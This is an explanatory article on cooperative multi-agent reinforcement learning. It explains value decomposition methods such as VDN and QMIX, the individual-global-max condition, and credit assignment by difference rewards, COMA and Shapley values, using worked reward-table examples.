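# Value decomposition and graph-based coordination in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

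## Learning from one shared reward

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to do a task together. An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, and reinforcement learning trains it with a numerical reward instead of examples of correct behaviour. In the cooperative case, the whole team receives one reward for its members' combined actions. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives as examples of cooperative problems the vehicles and signals of a transport system and a factory with many interacting parts.

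A shared reward does not show how much each agent contributed. Value decomposition addresses this by learning a value for the team's joint action that is computed from one value per agent, so that each agent can later choose its action alone. Graph methods let agents coordinate further by scoring pairs of actions or by exchanging features with neighbours.

### The setting

Researchers usually model the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it with $n$ agents and a set of states, where a state is the complete situation at one moment. At each step, every agent $i$ simultaneously picks an action $a_i$, forming the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The state $s$ and the joint action determine the team's reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ and the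 probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation $o_i$, which generally reveals only part of that next state. The team aims to maximise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A single observation may not include all the relevant information, so an agent acts on its history $h_i$, the record of its actions and observations so far. A policy maps histories to actions, and a joint policy consists of one policy per agent. Policies that use only the latest observation are fairly common, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

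The problem is very large because each agent acts on its observation history. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations and act for four steps, each agent can face $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ different histories. Each agent then has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ deterministic policies, and the pair has over a billion joint policies. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete in the general finite case, so it takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case. If every agent could observe the full state, the problem would reduce to an ordinary single-agent one, solvable in polynomial time.

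### Q-learning and the size of the joint action space

Value decomposition builds on Q-learning, a method that estimates $Q(h, a)$, the future reward to expect after taking action $a$ at history $h$. After each step the learner forms a temporal-difference target, which is the reward it just received plus its own discounted estimate of the best that can follow, and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

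$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a') - Q(h,a)\,\big]$$

Here $h'$ is the history one step later. The learner mostly takes the greedy action, the one with the highest current value, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it acts at random to try the alternatives. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of values with a neural network and uses two additions to keep training stable. A replay buffer stores past experience, which the learner samples at random. A target network, an older copy of the network that the learner updates only occasionally, computes the target, so the target does not shift with every update. Under partial observability the network usually has recurrent layers, which summarise the history.

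A team can be treated as a single agent whose action is the joint action, but the maximum in the formula must then be taken over every joint action. In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020) give the example of eight agents with six actions each, which have $6^8 = 1{,}679{,}616$ joint actions. A ninth agent would raise the number above ten million. Even with eight agents, a standard deep Q-network would need a separate output for each joint action, and the team would try almost none of them more than a handful of times.

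### Who earned the reward

In cooperative multi-agent learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to a reward given to the whole team. Single-agent learning has its own version, which is to work out which past action led to the present reward. A team has to solve both problems. Two simple approaches avoid the issue, but they fail in different ways.

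The simplest approach is independent Q-learning, in which every agent runs Q-learning on its own history and action with the team's reward, treating its teammates as part of the environment. It needs no joint action space, and Amato notes that it can perform well. But an agent that stands still while a teammate scores receives the same reward as the scorer, so its value estimate for standing still goes up. Sunehag and colleagues call these spurious rewards.

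The scenery also changes. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the transition probabilities that agent $i$ faces at training time $t$ as

$$P_i^t(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid s)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions and $\pi_j^t$ for the policy of teammate $j$. The environment's own probabilities $P$ never change. The policies do, with every update, so agent $i$ is learning about a world that keeps moving. The usual guarantee that Q-learning converges assumes a fixed world, and Amato describes it as still an open question what independent Q-learners converge to, or under which assumptions.

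Yamaguchi measured the effect on square grids with sides of 8 to 32 cells, where all agents had to reach one goal. Success rates were high only on small grids with few agents, and collapsed as the grid or the number of agents grew. Each agent earned its own reward for arriving, so a non-stationary environment can hurt learning even when agents don't share a reward. However, the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because success required every agent to arrive, which gets harder with more agents anyway, and crowding also makes exploration harder.

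Teammates' exploration adds further noise. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that if each of $n$ agents acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$, then at least one of them does so with probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$. For eight agents and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 34% of all steps. An independent learner cannot tell whether a low reward came from a teammate's exploration or from chance. Sunehag and colleagues cite a classic result from 1998 in which independent Q-learners failed on a game with two agents, three actions each and no states. Replay buffers can make learning harder still, because agents that sample separately from their own buffers train on different old episodes. Early deep versions of independent Q-learning did better without the buffer.

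Even perfect individual values may not be enough for agents to coordinate. Suppose two agents must both go left or both go right, and either choice is equally good. Each agent then values left and right equally, so one may go left while the other goes right.

The opposite approach is the central learner already described, which pools all observations and scores joint actions. Its environment is stationary because it is the only learner. But the joint action space is large, and the learner must collect every agent's observations and send out actions at every step, even after training. Sunehag and colleagues found a subtler failure, which they named the "lazy agent". One agent happens to learn something useful first. When the other explores, it mostly gets in the way and the team's reward drops, so the learner comes to favour joint actions in which the second agent does very little. The second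 agent then never gets the practice it would need to become useful.

Their example is a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. One player has become the better scorer. Shots by the weaker player have much worse outcomes on average, so that player learns not to shoot. Later authors use the term more widely. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) applies it to agents that stop contributing because they cannot tell whether they caused the reward, a failure that affects independent learners as much as central ones.

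Sunehag and colleagues object to giving each agent its own reward because designing such rewards by hand is difficult even for a single agent. They note that only a small class of added rewards is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. Rewards that measure an agent's effect on the whole system have good properties, but they can require unavailable knowledge of the system's state.

The difficulty also arises outside Q-learning. *COSAC* (2026) describes a team of four small language models that answer science questions in turn, each reading the earlier answers. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the correct answer, estimating each agent's credit gave an average training performance of 0.721, compared with 0.663 for the MA-GRPO baseline. The final rewards were 0.910 and 0.838, but their error bars overlap, and the experiment used only ten questions.

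### Training together, acting apart

Most current methods compromise by using centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm may use all agents' histories and actions, and sometimes the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato traces the idea to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has defined it formally.

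In the value-based form, each agent has a utility $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, a learned score for each of its actions. A mixer function combines the utilities of the chosen actions into one joint value $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{h}$ collects all the histories. Training compares only $Q_{tot}$ with the team's reward, using the same temporal-difference target as before. The error flows back through the mixer into each utility, which is how agents receive credit. No utility is trained to predict its own reward, and Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a utility only ranks an agent's actions. Adding 100 to all of one agent's utilities would not change what it does.

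For this to work, the agents' separate choices must agree with the joint value. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the condition individual-global-max, or IGM:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big)$$

Under this condition, the agents' individually best actions together maximise $Q_{tot}$. Agents can therefore act alone after training, and training itself becomes computationally feasible. Searching each of the eight agents' six actions separately finds the maximum in the target, which means checking 48 values instead of 1,679,616 joint actions.

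### IGM, exact and faithful

IGM ties the utilities only to the learned $Q_{tot}$, which may be wrong. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting joint action as optimal "with respect to the learned" joint value. Let $Q^*(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ be the true joint value, the reward the team can expect if it takes $\mathbf{a}$ now and plays as well as possible afterwards. A decomposition is exact if $Q_{tot}$ equals $Q^*$ for every joint action. It is faithful if the actions that maximise each agent's own utility together maximise $Q^*$.

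IGM and exactness together imply faithfulness: the separate choices maximise $Q_{tot}$, and $Q_{tot}$ is $Q^*$. Neither is enough alone, and a one-step game from Son and colleagues shows what can happen. Two agents choose among A, B and C, and the team receives:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Three methods were trained on the same task with completely random exploration. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) add up the agents' individual utilities. QMIX combines them with a function that never decreases when a utility increases. QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value alongside a sum of utilities, and trains the sum to reach its maximum for the same joint action as the joint value.

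| Method | Learned value of (A, A) | Agents' choices | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | −5.42 | (C, B) | 0 |
| QMIX | −8.08 | (B, C) | 0 |
| QTRAN (its sum) | 8.00 | (A, A) | 8 |

VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all satisfy IGM. With VDN and QMIX, the agents correctly follow a joint value that is wrong about the best joint action, so they get 0 when 8 was available. QTRAN's sum is faithful but far from exact. It gives 6.13 to the joint action (A, B), whose true reward is −12. This error doesn't affect the agents' choices, because 6.13 is still below 8.00. Amato makes the general point that the values of inferior actions may be wrong as long as they stay below the value of the best one.

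Hu and colleagues prove that a mixer with no restrictions can fail in the reverse way, fitting every reward exactly but violating IGM because the agents' utilities favor the wrong actions. In the game above, if both agents' utilities for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, the mixer can treat these numbers as labels and learn that the pair (1, 1) is worth 8, that (1, 2) is worth −12, and so on through the table. $Q_{tot}$ is then right everywhere, but each agent picks C, the action with its highest utility, and the team gets 0.

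In some tasks, $Q_{tot}$ cannot both satisfy IGM and equal the true values. In the left-or-right game, the two best joint actions are (left, left) and (right, right). Baisero and colleagues state IGM for sets of equally good actions, and under that definition the true values violate it, because if left and right were both best for each agent separately, (left, right) would also have to be best for the team. A $Q_{tot}$ that slightly favours (left, left) is inexact, but it satisfies IGM and is perfectly faithful.

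Partial observability is harder to overcome. Suppose one agent sees the result of a coin toss and the other must name it without seeing it. The best joint action depends on the coin, but the second agent has the same history, and therefore the same utilities, whichever side comes up. No mixer can fix this, because the agents act without it. Son and colleagues call a task factorizable only if utilities satisfying IGM exist at every joint history, so this task is not factorizable.

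## Summing agent values

The simplest mixer is the sum, which Sunehag and colleagues use in value-decomposition networks (VDN). A sum always satisfies IGM and has no parameters of its own. But it can only represent joint values that are sums of per-agent values, and how much this matters depends on the task.

### One error for every agent

Each agent has a recurrent neural network that takes in its latest observation and outputs one utility per action. VDN then adds the utilities of the actions the agents took:

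$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

In its one-step form, training compares this sum with the target

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i', a_i')$$

and adjusts the networks to shrink $(y - Q_{tot})^2$. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of agent $i$'s network, the gradient of this loss is $-2\,(y - Q_{tot})\,\partial Q_i / \partial \theta_i$. The error $y - Q_{tot}$ is the same for every agent. When the team does better than $Q_{tot}$ predicted, every agent's chosen action goes up in value, even if one of the agents did nothing useful.

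Credit emerges only over many such updates. Suppose agent 2 scores while agent 1 stands still, and both utilities rise. At other times agent 1 stands still and nobody scores, so its utility for standing still falls again, while agent 2's utility for shooting keeps rising. Once agent 2's utility predicts the goal, the error is near zero and agent 1's utility barely changes when agent 2 scores. An independent learner compares $y$ with its own $Q_i$ alone, so a teammate's goal still produces an error, however well the teammate could predict it. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author as the VDN paper, describes an agent's credit as depending on how well its state and action predict the team's return.

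The agents can act separately because each action appears in only one term of the sum. Changing $a_1$ changes $Q_1$ and nothing else, so the largest total comes from making each term as large as possible:

$$\max_{\mathbf{a}} \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \sum_i \max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Baisero and colleagues add that the agents' shortfalls from their best utilities also sum. If agent 1's action has a utility 2 below its best and agent 2's has a utility 3 below its best, the joint action's $Q_{tot}$ is 5 below the maximum. A joint action therefore maximises $Q_{tot}$ exactly when every agent has chosen one of its own best actions. This is the IGM condition, and it holds even when an agent has several best actions.

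### The credit in closed form

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out which utilities this training produces. They studied an idealised version of it: hold the targets $y$ fixed, find the utilities whose sum has the smallest average squared error on a dataset, compute new targets and repeat. When every agent observes the full state $s$, one round gives

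$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid s, a_i] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid s] + w_i(s), \qquad \sum_i w_i(s) = 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y \mid s, a_i]$ is the average target in state $s$ when agent $i$ takes $a_i$ and its teammates act as they did in the data, and $\mathbb{E}[y \mid s]$ is the average target over all joint actions in that state.

At the best fit, the errors for each action of agent $i$ must average to zero, since otherwise shifting that action's utility would reduce the squared error. So $Q_i(s, a_i)$ equals the average target for $a_i$ minus the average sum of the teammates' utilities when agent $i$ takes $a_i$. If the teammates choose independently of agent $i$, that sum has the same average for every action, so each utility is $\mathbb{E}[y \mid s, a_i]$ minus a term that doesn't depend on $a_i$. The agents' average utilities must sum to $\mathbb{E}[y \mid s]$, and giving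 each agent an equal share produces the factor $(n-1)/n$ in the formula. The $w_i$ cover all unequal shares. For example, raising all of agent 1's utilities by 1 and lowering all of agent 2's by 1 changes neither the sum nor any agent's choice.

In a one-step game, two agents can each rest or work. Agent 1's work earns the team a reward of 3, and agent 2's earns 5.

| | Agent 2 rests | Agent 2 works |
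|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 rests | 0 | 5 |
| Agent 1 works | 3 | 8 |

If both agents explore uniformly at random, the average reward is 4, and the formula subtracts half of that, 2, from the average reward for each action. The average is 2.5 when agent 1 rests and 5.5 when it works, so its utilities are 0.5 and 3.5. For agent 2, the averages are 1.5 and 6.5, so its utilities are −0.5 and 4.5. The four sums are 0, 5, 3 and 8, which match the rewards in the table. Setting $w_1 = -0.5$ and $w_2 = 0.5$ gives the more natural utilities of 0 and 3 for agent 1, and 0 and 5 for agent 2.

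Independent Q-learners would learn the unadjusted averages, 2.5 and 5.5 for agent 1 and 1.5 and 6.5 for agent 2. These rank the actions in the same order as VDN's values, because VDN only subtracts a constant. In a fully observed one-step game with fixed exploration, then, the sum does not change which actions the agents prefer, but it does change the errors and the level of the learned values. When agent 1 works, the reward is 3 or 8 depending on what agent 2 does, so an independent learner's error never settles at zero, whereas VDN's does. The level matters when the game is one step in a longer task, because the target for the earlier step uses the maximum value. VDN's maximum is 8, which is correct. The maximum for an independent agent 1 is 5.5, which is too low because agent 2 rested half the time while exploring.

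The closed form assumes that every agent explores independently of the others, with some chance of taking each of its actions, and that every agent's observation reveals the underlying state. Wang, Ren and colleagues show that a formula without either assumption would also solve a much broader family of least-squares problems that has no known general solution. Practical training meets these conditions only roughly. For instance, a replay buffer mixes episodes from different stages of training. If both agents mostly rested early on and mostly worked later, their actions are correlated in the buffer even though they chose independently at every stage. The formula also describes only a single round, and over many rounds additive Q-learning can diverge.

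### When rewards do not add up

For two agents with two actions each, a sum of agent values can match the reward table only if the two diagonals have equal totals. In the rest-or-work game, both totals are 8. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a table that a sum fits badly. The rewards are 8 if both agents take the risky action, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. One diagonal totals 8 and the other −24, so the best additive fit misses every entry by 8, even with more data.

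The agents still choose correctly in this game. Under uniform exploration, each agent's utility is 0 for the risky action and −4 for the safe one, so both choose the risky action and earn 8. The decomposition is faithful but not exact. The three-action game from Son and colleagues, where VDN failed, is the same table with the safe action listed twice. A random teammate now plays safe two-thirds of the time, which lowers the risky action's utility to −3.11, below the −1.78 of the safe ones. The best joint action is unchanged, but the team fails to choose it because each agent's utilities average over its teammate's actions during exploration.

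A different version of the problem arises in redundant systems. Suppose that a machine has two pumps and needs only one, that keeping it running is worth 10 and that each repair costs 2. The team earns 0 if neither agent repairs its pump, 8 if one does and 6 if both do. Under uniform exploration, the team earns an average of 7 when a given agent repairs and 4 when it does nothing, so both agents learn to repair and the team gets 6 instead of 8. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a two-component repair game of this kind to show how redundancy exposes the limits of value decomposition. The agents' choices also interact when a machine needs both pumps, but then each agent is right to repair whenever its teammate does.

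Additive rewards do not guarantee that VDN's sum is exact once the game has more than one step. Sunehag and colleagues motivate the sum with a team reward of the form $r_1(o_1, a_1) + r_2(o_2, a_2)$. The team's value then splits exactly into the expected returns from $r_1$ and $r_2$. But each return can depend on the whole state and on both agents' actions, because what agent 2 does now may change what agent 1 can earn later. VDN approximates each return with a function of one agent's history.

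*Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025) gives an exact condition for the team's value to be a sum of local values when each agent has a local state and a local reward and the team follows a fixed policy. The sum is exact for all local rewards if and only if the team's transition matrix is separable, meaning that it is a weighted combination of transition matrices in which the agents move independently. Chen and Peng call a non-separable system entangled, by analogy with quantum physics. Drivers on a ride-hailing platform are entangled, for example, because an order that one driver accepts is no longer available to the others. The distance to the nearest separable matrix bounds the error of the sum. For index policies, a common class of scheduling rules, the error grows only as $\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ agents, so the error per agent shrinks as the system grows. This helps explain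 why sums of local values work well in large fleets, although the result applies to evaluating a given policy, not to finding the best one.

### Other ways to assign credit

VDN's utilities are a kind of counterfactual. They compare what happens when an agent takes a particular action with what happens on average. Older methods make such a comparison explicitly, and the best known is the difference reward:

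$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i))$$

The difference reward $D_i$ is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$ instead. The subtracted amount does not depend on agent $i$'s action, so any action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount. An early form, the "Wonderful Life" reward in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, also aims to remove the noise that other agents' activity adds. Garrido-Merchán proves that difference rewards preserve every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no single agent can gain by switching actions. A team stuck on the safe action in the risky game therefore stays stuck.

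Computing $D_i$ takes a simulator, or a known reward function, that can replay the same moment with one action changed. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that the default action is often hard to choose as well. Their method, COMA, is a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of an agent's actions directly instead of deriving its choices from utilities. During training, a central network called the critic estimates the value $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ of a joint action, and each agent learns from

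$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i'))$$

The baseline averages the critic's values over agent $i$'s possible actions, weighted by its own policy, while holding the teammates' actions fixed, so it needs no default action. To limit computation, the critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs a value for each of agent $i$'s actions. An agent with six actions therefore needs six outputs instead of one for every joint action. Because the baseline does not depend on the action agent $i$ took, it reduces the gradient's noise without changing its expected value.

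Averaging COMA's credit $A_i$ over the teammates' actions, with all agents following the policy that collected the data, gives $\mathbb{E}[y \mid s, a_i] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid s]$. VDN's utility is this amount plus an equal share of the average, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid s]/n$. Wang, Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case in which every joint action earns the same reward: COMA assigns each agent 0 and VDN assigns it $1/n$ of the reward. COMA's credit is sufficient for a policy gradient method, which needs only the relative values of actions. Q-learning uses $Q_{tot}$ in its own targets, so the utilities must add up to the right total.

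COMA's weak point is its critic, which must learn values for joint actions from targets that change as it learns. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network to predict the immediate reward and computes difference rewards from its predictions. The network must still predict rewards for every joint action, but training it is ordinary regression because its targets are rewards the team has received.

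In *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) use a weighted sum of utilities as the critic, in a method they call DOP. The teammates' terms then cancel out of COMA's comparison, so each agent's update depends only on its own utility and is free of noise from the teammates' actions. They prove, for values stored in tables and under mild assumptions, that small policy changes towards actions with higher utilities never lower the team's expected return, even though the sum cannot represent the true joint value. Larger changes can overshoot. In the pump game, two agents that each repair half the time earn 5.5 on average. Raising both repair rates together helps until they reach 80%, where the average is 6.4. A Q-learner that jumps straight to its greedy action goes past that point and gets 6.

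### Shapley credit

Difference rewards do not generally add up to the team's reward. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three agents who earn 4, 4 and 1 alone. Any pair earns 3 more than its members earn separately, and all three together earn 14. Removing either agent 1 or agent 2 lowers the team's reward by 6, and removing agent 3 lowers it by 3. The three difference rewards add up to 15 rather than 14 because they count part of the teamwork more than once.

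The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by crediting each agent with the amount that the team's reward rises when it joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Agent 3 adds 1 if it joins first, 4 if it joins second and 3 if it joins last, so its credit is 2.67. Agents 1 and 2 each get 5.67, and the total is 14. A difference reward counts only what an agent adds when it joins last. With $n$ agents, computing the exact Shapley value requires measuring each agent's contribution to $2^{n-1}$ groups of teammates, so methods usually sample some of the orders instead.

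When both agents work in the rest-or-work game, the four kinds of credit are as follows. The difference reward and the Shapley value use resting as the default action, and COMA's agents choose actions at random.

| Credit when both work | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN utility (with $w_i = 0$) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Difference reward | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| COMA | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 5 | 8 |

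In every case, agent 1 gets 3 more credit for working than for resting, and agent 2 gets 5 more. The credits stop agreeing when the reward for one agent's action depends on what the other does. If both agents repair in the pump game, each has a difference reward of −2 because the other's repair would have been enough. VDN still rates repairing 3 higher than doing nothing, because each agent's utility cannot depend on its teammate's current action.

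Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, brought the Shapley value into Q-learning. Their training error is

$$r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s', a_i') - \sum_i \delta_i(s, a_i)\, Q_i(s, a_i)$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ took its greedy action and a learned weight otherwise. Setting every $\delta_i$ to 1 gives VDN back. In their view, VDN goes wrong only in how it treats the agents' inferior actions. They also derive that agents who all act optimally should get equal credit. This is hard to square with the rest-or-work game, where the Shapley value gives 3 and 5, not 4 and 4.

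In one test of SHAQ, eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. Two agents that capture a prey together earn 10, and an agent that tries alone incurs a penalty. SHAQ solved the game at every penalty tested. VDN also did well, while COMA failed. In one snapshot, two agents making a capture had credits of 4.29 and 4.06. In another, two agents that stood next to a prey without trying to capture it had 3.29 and 3.12, and two that were far from any prey had 2.47 and 2.84. The order is sensible, although it comes from only two hand-picked moments. In a simple StarCraft battle, the utilities of optimal actions were nearly equal across agents for both SHAQ and VDN.

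The theory behind SHAQ assumes that two groups of agents can always earn at least as much together as they can separately. The pump game violates this assumption because either agent can earn 8 alone, but the pair can earn at most 8 together. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the related objection that Shapley methods assume a single team of all agents and work poorly on tasks that need several smaller groups. Shapley credit is still spreading, however. *CASI* (2026) uses it to train language models that search for information, comparing different sets of their retrieval actions from the same saved starting point.

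### The original experiments

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on two-player games in small grid worlds, where each player sees only a 5-by-5 window reaching four squares ahead. In Switch, the players start at opposite ends of a map and earn a point each for reaching the far side. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out. In Fetch, a player earns 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it home, and the best strategy is for one player to reach the pickup point as the other gets back. Switch and Fetch each have an open map, a map with one corridor and a map with two, making six tasks. The seventh, Checkers, has apples behind a wall of lemons. One player earns 10 for an apple and loses 10 for a lemon, while the other earns or loses only 1, so the second player should clear the lemons and leave the apples to the first.

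The researchers compared VDN with independent learners and central learners, running each design ten times on each task for 50,000 episodes per run. Every version of VDN with separate agents did better on average than both. A central learner that used a sum of two values did better than one that scored every joint action, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from the sum itself, not only from giving each agent a smaller input. The scores are relative to the best design on each task, and the researchers designed the tasks to require coordination, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence of how VDN would do on other problems. Wang, Gu and colleagues later found that VDN did well on four StarCraft maps and badly on two others.

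Summing agent values was not always enough. In Fetch with one corridor, training VDN agents with separate networks still produced a lazy agent. Giving both agents the same network weights helped, because whatever one learns the other learns too. But agents with the same weights act the same way in the same situation, which is a problem when they meet head-on in a corridor. The researchers therefore added an identity code to each agent's observation. With shared weights and identity codes, the agents learned one-corridor Fetch perfectly and did better on Switch than with shared weights alone. Sharing weights hurt performance in Checkers, where one player's rewards are ten times as large as the other's and a single network has to produce both scales. Letting the agents' networks exchange information generally slowed learning but helped in Checkers. It also requires the agents to communicate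 while they act.

The researchers also plotted the two utilities during a game of Fetch. The players were never told which of them had earned a reward, but each agent's utility rose shortly before its own pickups and deliveries. The closed form does not guarantee this split. In a fully observed task, the $w_i(s)$ can move any amount of value from one agent to the other in each state, so a utility's level need not reflect that agent's contribution. In Fetch, each player usually sees only its own surroundings. If the players' histories can occur in any combination, agent 2 cannot cancel a shift in agent 1's utility that depends on what only agent 1 sees. Only a constant can then move between the utilities, so the rises and falls of each belong to its own agent.

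## Monotonic mixing and the joint actions it can miss

IGM allows many mixers besides a sum. It holds whenever raising one agent's utility never lowers $Q_{tot}$, because the agents' separate greedy choices then also maximize $Q_{tot}$. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) built the QMIX method on this weaker condition in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

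### The mixer and its hypernetworks

Each agent in QMIX has a recurrent network like VDN's, with the agent's previous action as an extra input. Agents sometimes act at random during training, so the utilities alone do not determine which action the agent took.

The mixer is another small network. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the list of utilities of the actions the agents took, a mixer with one hidden layer computes

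$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}_2(s)^\top\, \mathrm{ELU}\big(W_1(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1(s)\big) + b_2(s)$$

The entries of the weights $W_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ are non-negative, while the biases $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $b_2$ can have either sign. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number $x$ into $e^x - 1$, whereas the more common ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. With non-negative weights, negative utilities tend to stay negative through the mixer, so a ReLU could cut off the gradient to every agent at once.

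Separate networks called hypernetworks take the global state $s$ as input and output the mixer's weights and biases, with an absolute value keeping the weights non-negative. This lets the state raise or lower $Q_{tot}$. Feeding the state directly into the mixer alongside the utilities would be simpler, but the non-negative weights would then prevent $Q_{tot}$ from falling as any feature of the state increased, including an enemy's health. The agents don't need the mixer or the hypernetworks after training, so they can act without seeing the global state.

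The mixer also changes how credit reaches the agents. The gradient of the loss for agent $i$'s weights $\theta_i$ is

$$-2\,(y - Q_{tot})\;\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\;\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

In VDN, the middle factor is 1 for every agent. In QMIX, it can vary across agents and states, so an agent whose utility barely affects $Q_{tot}$ in some state receives only a small update there. The hypernetworks learn these factors from the same team error that trains the rest of the model, without any signal about which agent caused the reward.

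### Why monotonic mixing gives IGM

QMIX's constraint is that $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \ge 0$ for every agent. It holds because all the mixer's weights are non-negative and ELU always increases. To see why it gives IGM, start from any joint action and switch the agents to their greedy actions one at a time. Each switch raises that agent's utility or leaves it unchanged, so $Q_{tot}$ cannot fall. With two agents and a mixer $f$:

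$$f\big(Q_1(a_1),\, Q_2(a_2)\big) \;\le\; f\big(\max Q_1,\, Q_2(a_2)\big) \;\le\; f\big(\max Q_1,\, \max Q_2\big)$$

The greedy joint action therefore has the highest $Q_{tot}$.

The derivative may be zero. If $Q_{tot}$ does not depend on agent 2's utility in some state, all of agent 2's actions tie in $Q_{tot}$ even though their utilities differ. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires only that the agents' greedy joint actions are among those that maximise $Q_{tot}$, which is all that decentralised execution needs.

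### What QMIX can represent that a sum cannot

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues give a game with two agents and two actions:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 8 |

A sum of per-agent utilities would give both diagonals of this table the same total, but they total 8 and 2, so no sum fits it exactly. The best-fitting sum gives −1.5 to (A, A), 2.5 to each mixed pair and 6.5 to (B, B). A monotonic mixer can fit the table exactly. Suppose each agent's utility is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the mixer computes $x + 6\max(0, x - 1)$, where $x = Q_1 + Q_2$. This function never decreases, and it gives 0 for (A, A), 1 for the mixed pairs and 8 for (B, B).

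VDN's agents still choose (B, B), so its error does no harm in this one-step game. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues added an earlier step to show how the error can do harm. In that step, agent 1 chooses between this table and one that pays 7 whatever the agents do. They trained VDN and QMIX for 5,000 episodes with fully random exploration. VDN learned a maximum of 6.51 for the table that pays up to 8, so agent 1 chose the other table and the team earned 7. QMIX learned a maximum of 8.00 and the team earned 8.

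They also compared the methods on random one-step games in which the best reward was always 10. With two to four agents and two to four actions, QMIX's learned maximum came much closer to 10 than VDN's.

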